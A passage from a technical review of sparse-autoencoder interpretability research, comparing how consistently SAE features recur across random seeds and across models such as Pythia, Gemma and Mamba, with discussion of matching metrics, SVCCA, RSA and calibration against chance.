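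Matching decoder vectors isn't enough to show that two features have similar effects. In one check, Li copied an SAE, kept every decoder vector in place, and gave each feature the encoder vector and bias of another feature. Each original feature had a perfect match by decoder cosine, but none of the pairs had similar effects, because the matched features were active on different parts of the images.

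Activation similarity predicted similar effects well. Li measured it as the cosine between two features' activations, which is close to the Pearson correlation when features are rarely active. With a threshold fitted on separate data, activation similarity alone was wrong for 41, 57 and 45 pairs in the three settings, or about 2% of the 2,560 pairs in each. A rule based on encoder and decoder cosines was wrong for 65, 56 and 81 pairs. Combining activation similarity with the decoder cosine and the relative strength of the activations gave 42, 27 and 28 errors. All of these pairs were already the best available match by decoder cosine, so the result doesn't show that activation similarity would work as well without that first step.

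The relationship was weaker when more layers followed the SAE. In the two settings with the SAE at layer 11, the difference between what two features added at that layer had a rank correlation of about 0.98 with the difference between their effects on the output. With the SAE at layer 6, the correlation was 0.86. The layer 6 SAEs also had many more active features, so the extra layers may not be the only cause. Li found one pair of features that consistently looked interchangeable at layer 11 but had clearly different effects on the output, even on new images.

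At layer 6, comparing two features at the layer itself took an additional 0.010 seconds per pair, while running the rest of the model took 1.081 seconds. For a full set of 6,144 features, that is about one minute compared with almost two hours. Li therefore suggests screening pairs at the layer and measuring the output only where the final effect matters.

His test compares two SAEs on one image model, so it concerns consistency, not universality. Features with the same activations could have different effects in two separately trained models, because the models' later layers differ. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives some reason for caution about assuming that matched features have the same effects. For small transformers trained from different seeds, at least 98% of SAE features in the later layers had a match with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.5. But predictions about the causal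 role of the models' components transferred poorly from one seed to another, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7. These predictions were about components of the transformers rather than SAE features, so they don't show whether the matched features had different effects.

Language models with the same tokenizer would allow a direct test, because their logits refer to the same vocabulary. Researchers could remove matched features from both models and correlate the resulting changes in log probability at each token. They would need to test a feature only where it is active, since removing an inactive feature does nothing. With 32 active features per token, a sample of one million tokens would still require 32 million partial runs of each model, a large computation for one comparison.

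## How far do feature sets from different random seeds agree?

Published figures for the agreement between SAEs that differ only in their random seed range from 3% to more than 90%. This spread comes partly from how researchers compute agreement and partly from real differences between the SAEs.

### Shared features in Pythia and Llama

The most widely cited figures are for TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens. Under their strict rule, which sets a threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

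These percentages are less exact than they look. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported 53% for SAEs with the same size, layer and number of training tokens, using the same matching rule. Neither publication explains the difference. The 2026 conference version keeps the 42% and 30% from the 2025 preprint but drops the preprint's remark that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed.

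Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and measured what share of one SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the others. The share fell from 58% with two SAEs to about 35% with nine. If every feature had the same 42% chance of turning up in each new run, only 0.58⁸ ≈ 1.3% would be missing from all eight other SAEs, so features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. A power law fit the decline significantly better when it levelled off above zero. This suggests that some features would stay unique to one run however many SAEs were trained, though nine seeds are few for such an extrapolation.

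Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. With that many runs, they could estimate how often each feature reappears. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. That 10% is far below the 35% for Pythia-160M, but the two studies differ in model, type of layer and SAE size. Gerasimov and colleagues also compare only decoder vectors, so a feature can count as reappearing even if its encoder vector differs between runs.

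### A mean similarity of 0.80

Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion using the same language model, Pythia-160M. They trained seven kinds of SAE on its residual stream at layer 8. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on 500 million tokens. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. TopK and BatchTopK scored highest of the seven, and BatchTopK's score was still rising when training ended.

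As in their synthetic data, matched features from two TopK SAEs were more similar when they were active more often:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The rarest group is too small to affect the overall score much. Frequency also leaves much of the variation unexplained. In the second group, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.295, so many of these rare features have an excellent match while others have almost none. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were the most likely to have no counterpart in any other run. But a significant number of their unmatched features were active more often than features that all nine SAEs shared. The 2026 version of their paper adds a plot in which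 similarity does not rise steadily with frequency.

Song and colleagues also checked whether similar vectors have similar explanations. They used a language model to explain each feature in a matched pair, then used another prompt to get a rating from 1 to 10 of how similar the two explanations were. They averaged the ratings of 20 pairs in each range of cosine similarity. The average was 1.71 for pairs with a cosine below about 0.11, 4.12 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, and 8.28 for pairs above 0.58. The top range contains 83% of all pairs and extends to a cosine of 1, so its average doesn't show whether two features with a cosine of 0.6 usually have the same explanation.

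### Why 42% and 0.80 can both be right

Song and colleagues present their result as evidence that high consistency is attainable, in contrast to the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found. However, the two headline figures are not directly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose report the share of features that pass a threshold, while Song and colleagues report an average cosine.

The explanation experiment gives the number of pairs at each level of similarity, which allows a rough conversion. About 17% of pairs had a cosine below 0.58, so at most about 83% can have passed 0.7. At least about 48% must have passed it for the mean to reach 0.80. (Both bounds are new calculations.) By decoder cosine alone, the SAEs of Song and colleagues therefore shared between about 48% and 83% of their features. Adding a condition on the encoder could only lower that share.

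*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Denis Lim and colleagues, reports both a mean similarity and the share of features that pass a threshold for the same SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 features on Pythia-160M from three seeds. The mean cosine between a feature and its best match was 0.80, the same as the PW-MCC of Song and colleagues, while 67% of features had a match of at least 0.7 in both of the other runs. Someone could use these results to stress agreement by quoting the mean, or disagreement by pointing out that a third of the features failed the test.

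Song and colleagues also tried a range of hyperparameters for each kind of SAE and kept the configuration with the highest final PW-MCC, averaged over three runs. Their figure of 0.80 therefore shows what a TopK SAE can reach when tuned for consistency. An SAE tuned for reconstruction might well score lower, because a larger *k* always improves reconstruction but can reduce agreement. Paulo and Belrose don't describe choosing hyperparameters for consistency.

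The experiments also differ in other ways. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia SAEs were twice as large and used the output of an MLP layer instead of the residual stream. They were also trained on 16 times as many tokens, which should have raised agreement, so training time can't explain why their figure is lower.

### Size, sparsity, training time and layer

In the Pythia-160M experiments, larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features. EleutherAI tried a more lenient rule that counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings gave it the same partner, regardless of cosine similarity. More than 30% of features still differed between SAEs with 131,000 features. The group could not test larger SAEs because one matching at that size took 8 hours and over 300 GB of memory. The lower figure for Llama 3 8B fits the trend with SAE size but is weak evidence for it, since that comparison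 also changed the language model and the training text.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that dictionary size had no uniform effect on agreement between runs. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features on three layers of each of three models, and counted the features that reappeared in at least 95% of other runs. From the smallest size to the largest, the share of such features rose from 34% to 39% in layer 4 of GPT-2 and fell from 56% to 48% in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 51% to 57% and then dropped to 32%. Between the two largest sizes, the share of features in that layer that almost never reappeared jumped from 10% to 47%. Such an abrupt change may reflect a training problem at that size, such as many dead features, more than a general effect of larger dictionaries.

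A larger *k* consistently reduces agreement, at least over the range tested on language models. In GPT-2, raising *k* from 32 to 80 lowered the share of features that reappeared in nearly every run from 62% to 50%, while the variance explained rose from 86% to 90%. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap fell as *k* rose. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active features leaves fewer ways to reconstruct the same activation, so different runs diverge less. A smaller *k* doesn't always increase agreement, since PW-MCC also fell when *k* was too small in the synthetic experiments of Song and colleagues.

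Lim and colleagues found the largest effect of *k*. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70m and counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3% at *k* = 256.

Most of the drop at *k* = 256 coincides with a training failure that left 69% of features dead, compared with 0.2% and 1.4% at the two lower settings. Only 21% of features were active at least 100 times in a test sample of 1.31 million tokens, and about 16% of those were stable. Lim and colleagues conclude that dead features do not explain the low stability, and leaving them out indeed doesn't restore it. But the surviving features had to do nearly all the reconstruction, so their instability may still result from the same training failure. The comparison between *k* = 64 and *k* = 128, where nearly all features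 were in use, is better evidence about the effect of *k* itself.

More training increases agreement, with diminishing returns. In the Pythia-70m SAEs with *k* = 64, the stable share of features that were clearly stable or unstable rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell early on, to 10% at a billion tokens, and then levelled off near 8%. Measurements on a briefly trained SAE can therefore greatly understate agreement, but longer training doesn't remove all dependence on the seed.

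Paulo and Belrose doubt that feature absorption is the main reason seeds disagree, because absorption gets worse with more training while overlap between seeds improves. Absorption could still contribute, since two runs could absorb different exceptions into different features. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but the test they used was designed for the residual stream and may not detect it in MLP layers.

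Agreement between seeds also depends on the layer, and the pattern varies between models. In GPT-2, 22% of features in layer 4 almost never reappeared, compared with 3% in layer 10. In Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and lower overlap in the early layers and the last one. The Gemma-2-2B SAEs were among the most consistent that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, with at most 4% of features almost never reappearing. This seems to contradict the impression from Llama that larger models give less consistent features, but an SAE's size relative to the dimension of the model's activations may matter more than its absolute size. An SAE with 16,384 features has about seven features per dimension of Gemma's activations, compared with 21 for GPT-2.

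### Are TopK or ReLU SAEs more consistent?

Early comparisons suggested that seeds made little difference. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun et al., 2024) used MMCS to compare seeds for SAEs trained to preserve a model's output instead of only its activations. Paulo and Belrose cite this paper and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* for the finding that GPT-2 SAEs with different seeds shared more than 90% of their features. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU.

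When Paulo and Belrose trained several kinds of SAE on GPT-2, the ReLU and Gated SAEs, which both use an L1 penalty, overlapped more across seeds than the TopK SAEs, even at equal sparsity. (A Gated SAE decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.) Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK SAEs were more consistent than ReLU SAEs. In their preprint, they obscured the conflict by describing the 30% overlap in Llama as a result for standard SAEs, although it came from TopK SAEs. In the 2026 version, they omit that description and state that TopK's advantage concerns only consistency as measured by PW-MCC.

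Gerasimov and colleagues make the most detailed comparison, again on layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 features. It includes JumpReLU, which sets a feature's value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
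| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At about the same sparsity, the ReLU SAE is much more consistent than the TopK SAE but reconstructs activations less well. Weaker reconstruction doesn't fully account for its consistency. The ReLU SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 explain almost the same share of the variance, and the ReLU SAE is still more consistent (76% versus 62%). However, it uses nearly three times as many active features, so no comparison in the table holds both sparsity and reconstruction equal.

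Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the loss having many local minima, so that different starting points lead to different solutions. The 2026 version of their paper adds that TopK may make this worse because it is discontinuous. If *k* is 2 and the second-largest and third-largest values are 1.70 and 1.69, a tiny change in the input can switch one feature off and another on at nearly full strength. Under ReLU, a feature's activation grows gradually from zero. JumpReLU is also discontinuous, and its consistency is lower than that of ReLU but higher than that of TopK at similar sparsity, so discontinuity may explain only part of the difference.

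Rare and dead features could explain why Song and colleagues got the opposite ranking. In their experiment, the ReLU SAE had a larger proportion of features in the lowest frequency groups, which lowered its PW-MCC. Suppose 30% of a ReLU SAE's features are dead and match only at the chance level, which is about 0.14 for 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, while the rest match at 0.95. The average is then 0.71, below TopK's 0.80, although the working features agree better. The ReLU SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues can't have had many such features, because a dead feature that kept its random starting direction would almost never have a match, and only 0.3% to 0.6% of their features had none. Their training includes an extra loss term that revives dead features.

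The model may also matter, because both studies that found higher agreement for ReLU SAEs used GPT-2. On current evidence, ReLU SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs at equal sparsity when most of their features are used, but they can lose this advantage when many features are rarely active. Researchers could test this by computing both metrics on the same SAEs, with and without the rarest features.

### Predicting stability from one run

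Training several SAEs to find the stable features of one is expensive. Lim and colleagues tested whether a single run already contains enough information to identify them. For each feature they calculated six statistics:

- how often it is active
- its average activation when active
- how much the reconstruction error rises without it
- the length of its encoder vector
- its encoder bias
- its "neighbor crowding", the average cosine between its decoder vector and the ten closest ones in the same SAE

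A logistic regression on the six statistics achieved an AUROC of 0.869 in predicting which features were stable. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and activation frequency alone reached 0.610.

The weak result for frequency seems to conflict with the steep rise that Song and colleagues reported, but Lim and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 100 activations in their sample, or about 76 per million tokens. This removes the two rarest groups in the earlier table, where similarity was lowest. Frequency predicts stability much less well among features that are active reasonably often.

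Lim and colleagues had expected crowding to make features less stable, because a crowded region should offer many nearly equivalent choices, while an isolated direction should be easy to find in every run. Their opposite result could arise if features in crowded regions passed the 0.7 threshold by matching a neighbour of their true counterpart. To check, they compared the activations of stable features and their matches on the same text. The median correlation was 0.90, and it was highest for the most crowded features. The median correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. A cosine of 0.7 or more therefore usually identified a feature that was active on the same tokens, although this doesn't show that the two features have the same effect on the model.

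The classifier also worked on other models. Fitted on Pythia-70m and applied to Pythia-160m, it scored 0.846, compared with 0.852 for a classifier fitted on Pythia-160m itself. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, but only after the researchers rescaled the six statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. It transferred poorly between stages of training: a classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on the same SAEs after a billion tokens. The method can therefore replace some repeated runs once someone has labelled the features of a comparable SAE. It predicts only the outcome of the seed comparison, so any flaws in how that comparison was set up also affect its predictions.

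### Data order and other conditions

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each used the same training data in the same order for every run. This isolates the effect of initialisation, but it may overstate how consistently the same features would reappear if the whole experiment were repeated. Lim and colleagues think the shared order probably raised their similarity scores, but they have not tested whether the features remain stable when the order changes.

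Comparing SAEs trained on different text would be an even harder test, which Song and colleagues acknowledge they did not examine. Gerasimov and colleagues mention one study of the influence of training data. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports better agreement between seeds when SAEs train on text that the language model itself generated.

Comparisons of feature sets also need to check whether the SAEs share a seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose therefore suspect that another group's success in matching Gemma Scope features between adjacent layers depended on the shared initialisation.

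A reported agreement score is hard to interpret without the metric and threshold, the vectors compared, the size of the SAE, *k*, the number of training tokens, and whether the runs shared their data order. Readers also need to know whether the researchers chose their settings to maximise agreement and whether the score includes inactive features, because at *k* = 256 including or excluding them changes the result of Lim and colleagues from 3% to 16%.

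When a study requires a feature to recur in all or nearly all runs, the share of features that count as stable depends on the number of runs. A feature with an 80% chance of reappearing in any given run has a 64% chance of appearing in both of two other runs, which is what Lim and colleagues require for stability. It would almost never appear in 95% of 95 other runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues require. The two studies' shares of stable features, 64% and 52%, are therefore not comparable.

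For Pythia-70m, 64.2% of all 8,192 features in a TopK SAE had a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some feature in each of two other runs. All three runs used *k* = 64, a billion training tokens and the same data order. Of the 8,192 features, 97.3% were active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

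## Can features be compared across different models?

Decoder cosines are unreliable between separately trained models, because the models don't share an activation space. Suppose model A has features at 0, 30 and 90 degrees in a plane, and model B has the same three features rotated by 90 degrees, to 90, 120 and 180. Each feature has a cosine of 0 with its counterpart, even though the angles between features are the same in both models. Nearest-neighbour matching would wrongly pair A's third feature with B's first, because their cosine is 1. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosines between counterparts average 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

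### Undoing the rotation

One solution is to estimate the rotation and reverse it. *Features of SAEs are universal*, the 2026 post on nine copies of Pythia-70m, does this by running the same text through two copies and storing their activation vectors as the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$. It then finds the rotation (or reflection) that brings the two closest together:

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert XR - Y \rVert_F$$

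This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution. The singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U S V^\top$ splits the matrix $X^\top Y$ into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation. Leaving out the stretch gives the solution, $R = UV^\top$.

When one copy's SAE was applied to another copy's activations, the average share of variance explained ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer. A negative value is worse than always predicting the mean activation. After the rotation, the average ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

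The improvement shows that the activations of the two copies have a similar overall shape, but it is weak evidence that their features are the same. In a control, an SAE given random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations explained 94% to 98% of the variance. Matching the covariance alone might therefore be enough to produce the high scores. A better test would check whether the same features are active on the same tokens after the rotation.

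The post also argues that the fitted rotations are statistically indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. This is hard to reconcile with its mean decoder cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 between copies, apparently measured without any rotation. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best cosines should fall to the chance baseline, which is below 0.2 for a set of 16,384 features. Rotating the activation space also rotates encoder and decoder vectors together, so it can't misalign one set without misaligning the other. The post doesn't explain the discrepancy. The SAEs may all have started from the same random decoder vectors and moved little during training, in which case the cosines would be high whatever the models had learned.

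*Features of SAEs are universal* states that earlier papers on universality also report cosines of around 0.9 between the decoder vectors of different models, but this is wrong for at least two of the papers it lists. Bricken and colleagues compared activations, not decoder vectors. Lan and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.9, but between two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same small model.

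### Features in a transformer and a Mamba model

Comparing activations avoids the problem of rotation, and it works even when the models have different architectures. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention layers and carries information forward in a state that it updates at every token. The two models share a tokenizer and training data.

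Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They ran a million tokens through both models and, for every Pythia feature, recorded the highest Pearson correlation with any feature in any layer of Mamba.

Each Pythia feature had almost 590,000 candidate matches, so some correlation would arise by chance. To measure how much, the team replaced the Mamba SAEs with random ones of the same size and sparsity. They also repeated the search in two easier settings, one with a second Pythia trained from a different seed and one with a second group of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

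| Compared with the original Pythia features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia with a different seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | below 0.196 (99% confidence) |

Retraining the SAEs alone lowers the average from a perfect 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed lowers it by a further 0.081, and changing the architecture by another 0.044. Much of the apparent difference between the two models therefore comes from SAE training.

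The effect of architecture is hard to measure precisely. Mamba has twice as many layers as the second Pythia, and so twice as many candidates, which may hide part of the effect. The numbers also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used a different text sample and reported averages of 0.81, 0.76 and 0.74, which attributes a drop of only 0.02 to the new architecture.

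More than a quarter of Pythia's features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matches this close usually involve simple features that respond to individual tokens. Two features for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83, while two broader features for books and other works had a correlation of about 0.36. Wang and colleagues explain that complex features can respond to the same theme but activate most strongly on different examples. A low correlation is therefore poor evidence that a feature is specific to one architecture, and they could not identify any architecture-specific features.

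They reduced this problem by comparing each feature's best correlation in Mamba with its best correlation in the second Pythia. A complex feature should score lower in both, so the difference between the two scores mostly reflects the architecture. For more than 60% of features, the difference was less than 0.05.

High correlations have a different weakness, since two single-word features may match only because both models were given the same words. The random baseline doesn't rule this out, because it replaces the SAEs but keeps the trained Mamba. SAEs trained on a Mamba with random weights would be a stronger baseline. However, Pythia features usually had their best match at about the same relative depth in Mamba, which the text alone doesn't obviously explain.

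Wang and colleagues also compared how transformers and Mamba perform induction, the mechanism that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", induction predicts "Potter". In transformers, one attention head records which token came before each position, and a second uses this record to find what followed the earlier "Harry". To find the equivalent in Mamba, the team replaced parts of its internal computation with values from a run on altered text, then measured how much the score of the correct token fell. It fell most when they replaced the state in layer 17. A short convolution in that layer combines the two tokens of the earlier pair and writes them into the state one position after the pair ends.

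The two architectures thus carry out much the same algorithm with a small difference in timing, which makes it more plausible that they also have similar features. But the experiments altered Mamba's states and did not alter matched features, so they don't show that features with correlated activations have the same function in both models.

### Comparing the arrangement of features

Lan and colleagues examine whether features are arranged in the same way in two models, even if their individual directions differ. Their method has four steps:

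1. Run the same text through both models, and pair each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it most.
2. Remove pairs with punctuation, spaces or padding among their five strongest tokens, pairs that share no word among those tokens, and pairs in which several features have the same partner.
3. Put the remaining decoder vectors in two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, so that row $i$ of each belongs to the same pair.
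4. Compare the matrices using measures that ignore rotation, and repeat the comparison with the pairs shuffled.

The activations determine the pairs and the decoder vectors determine the score, so a high score is not an automatic result of the matching.

One of the two measures is representational similarity analysis (RSA). It calculates the distance between every two features within each model, then checks whether the distances have the same order in both:

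$$\mathrm{RSA} = \mathrm{Spearman}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert,\; \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert\big) \quad \text{over all } i < j$$

Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of raw values. In the example of the three rotated features, the distances are 0.52, 1.41 and 1.00 in both models, so RSA is 1 even though every cosine between counterparts is 0. If we swap the partners of the second and third features, the distances in B become 1.41, 0.52 and 1.00, and RSA falls to −1.

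The other measure is singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It first uses a singular value decomposition to keep only the directions along which each model's vectors vary most. It then looks for a weighted combination of coordinates in each model, $a$ and $b$, such that the resulting values correlate as strongly as possible across the pairs:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{a,\,b}\; \mathrm{corr}(Xa,\; Yb)$$

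The search continues with new combinations that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the SVCCA score is the average of the correlations.

SVCCA is more lenient than RSA because it also ignores stretching, but it is informative only if there are many more pairs than retained directions. With three features in a plane, for example, SVCCA would be 1 even if the features were paired wrongly, since a linear transformation and a shift can carry any triangle exactly onto any other. In high dimensions, RSA could be low even when two models have much in common. Most decoder vectors there are nearly perpendicular, so almost all distances are close to 1.41 and their ranking depends on tiny differences.

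### Scores for Pythia and Gemma

Lan and colleagues compared features from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with features from layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. They found an SVCCA of 0.70, versus 0.009 for shuffled pairs, and an RSA of 0.195, versus 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Middle layers were generally the most similar, while the first layer of each model was no more similar to other layers than expected by chance.

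They also scored groups of features that respond to words from one category. These are the results for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m:

| Category | Pairs | SVCCA | SVCCA, shuffled | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
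| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

The shuffled scores rise as the groups get smaller, as expected for SVCCA. The two measures also rank the categories differently by similarity. Countries have the second-highest SVCCA score and nearly the lowest RSA score. In a comparison of Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B, countries scored 0.39 on SVCCA, which was not significantly higher than the score for shuffled pairs.

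*Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to more layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The highest SVCCA score was 0.73, between layers 14 and 19, compared with averages of 0.005 to 0.034 for random pairs. The highest RSA score was 0.22. These results agree well with those of Lan and colleagues but add little independent evidence, because the models and the method are the same.

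Son and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that people could develop interpretability tools on the smaller model and then use them "unchanged" on the larger one. Activation vectors have 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so a direction found in one can't be added to the activations of the other without a conversion. High SVCCA suggests that a linear conversion might work for the matched features, but researchers would still have to test this by intervening on the larger model.

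### The effect of filtering

The high scores describe a minority of the features, because Lan and colleagues typically kept only about 20% of the pairs. For the two Pythia layers in the table, 8,170 of 32,768 pairs remained after the token filter, and 4,796 after removing shared partners. In a comparison of two Llama models, only 7% remained, and the SVCCA score was 0.30.

Removing features that respond to punctuation can raise the SVCCA similarity score considerably. In a test with two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, filtering out features for full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94, while filtering out those for seven randomly chosen tokens had no effect. The removed features may still be meaningful, because a model may have gathered information about the whole sentence at the final punctuation mark. Two features active on exclamation marks could represent a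 name in one model and food in the other, and a small text sample might not distinguish them.

Requiring a shared word among the strongest tokens also favours features that respond to particular words, which are the features that matched best between Pythia and Mamba. More abstract features, for which universality would be more surprising, are less likely to pass the filter.

The text sample was small too, with 30,000 tokens for the Pythia models. Lan and colleagues got similar results with 90,000 tokens, but even that sample would miss many rare features.

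Pairs with shared partners usually lower the score. If five features in A have the same partner in B, five different rows of $X$ correspond to five identical rows of $Y$, and no linear transformation can map one vector to five different vectors. For layer 2 of Pythia-70m and layer 3 of Pythia-160m, removing these pairs raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. Most other layers changed much less, and a few scored slightly lower. Son and colleagues kept shared partners in one version of their comparison, and their highest SVCCA fell only from 0.73 to 0.69.

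When several features in one model match the same feature in another, some of those matches are poor, but others may reflect a real difference between the models, such as one having a broad feature where the other has several narrow ones. Excluding these matches makes it easier to measure how similar the remaining pairs are, but it also removes some of the evidence that the two feature sets differ. A filtered score should therefore always be reported with the share of features kept.

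### Similar spaces and identical features

A high score for the whole space doesn't mean that each feature has an exact counterpart. Suppose A and B both have features at 0, 5, 90 and 100 degrees. If we match 0 degrees in A with 5 in B, 5 with 0, 90 with 100, and 100 with 90, every match is wrong, but RSA is still 0.43. The broad arrangement is preserved because each feature's match is close to its true counterpart.

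The shuffled scores in the table are some evidence against this explanation for the Pythia results. Shuffling pairs within the emotions category lowered SVCCA from 0.83 to 0.15, so the match depends on more than the category. But several features in each model responded to the same word (four to "pain", for example), and the test can't show whether the right ones were paired. Features can also be active on similar tokens without having a similar arrangement. Lan and colleagues found sets of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA of only 0.03.

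SAE quality also affects the scores. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of Pythia-70m had an average SVCCA of only 0.376. A low score between two models may therefore result more from the SAEs than from differences between the models, unless SAEs trained on the same model score much higher.

A control experiment compared SAEs from the trained Pythia-70m with SAEs from a copy whose weights were random, apart from its token embeddings. Similarity was very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. This suggests that the text alone does not produce the high scores. The control would be more convincing with better SAEs, though, because these were trained only briefly, and even between trained models only 2% to 4% of pairs passed.

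### Calibration against chance

Researchers have compared models' whole representations of inputs, such as images or sentences, for longer than they have compared individual features. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which states that these representations become more alike as models grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that model size distorts much of the evidence for it.

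Width and depth can both inflate similarity scores between models. For many similarity measures, unrelated representations get a positive score that grows with $d/n$, the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score is more likely to be high by chance.

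To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle how inputs are paired between the two models and recalculate the score many times. They count a real score only to the extent that it exceeds a high percentile of the shuffled scores. If a study reports the best score across many layers, they also take the best score across layers in each shuffle.

After calibration, the trend towards greater global similarity in larger models largely disappeared. Inputs still had similar nearest neighbours in different models, though the distances between them differed. The measure of this local similarity is the share of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours that is the same in both models. The share expected by chance is only $k/(n-1)$ for $n$ inputs, regardless of the models' width. For 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs, that is 1%.

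*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds a less sharp contrast. When it requires the strength of each relation to match more closely, alignment weakens at both local and global scales. Under the strictest requirements, significant global alignment becomes less common than local alignment.

These studies don't overturn the results for SAE features. Width can inflate SVCCA scores, but Lan and colleagues already compared their pairs with shuffled ones, and calibration would barely change a score of 0.70 against 0.009 for shuffled pairs. However, beating shuffled pairs is a weak test, because even a rough correspondence between features would pass it. Researchers could usefully add a local measure that checks whether a feature's nearest neighbours in one model are the partners of its counterpart's nearest neighbours in the other.

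Sparse features may also help explain why neighbourhoods agree across models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) proposes that every model represents an input by the same small set of attributes, but with its own direction and weight for each attribute. Suppose two inputs each have four attributes and share three. If all weights are equal and the directions are nearly perpendicular, the cosine between the inputs is about 0.75 in any model. Unequal weights change the exact value, but inputs that share many attributes tend to remain neighbours.

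Bangachev and colleagues support the proposal with TopK SAEs trained on representations from many models. Feature activations from different models often agreed more closely than the original representations did, including between image and text models. If the proposal is right, activations are a better basis for comparing models than directions, because models share the attributes of an input but not the directions. But Bangachev and colleagues assume in their theory that the set of attributes is shared, and closer agreement between activations doesn't show that individual features correspond one to one.

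### Training one feature set on two models

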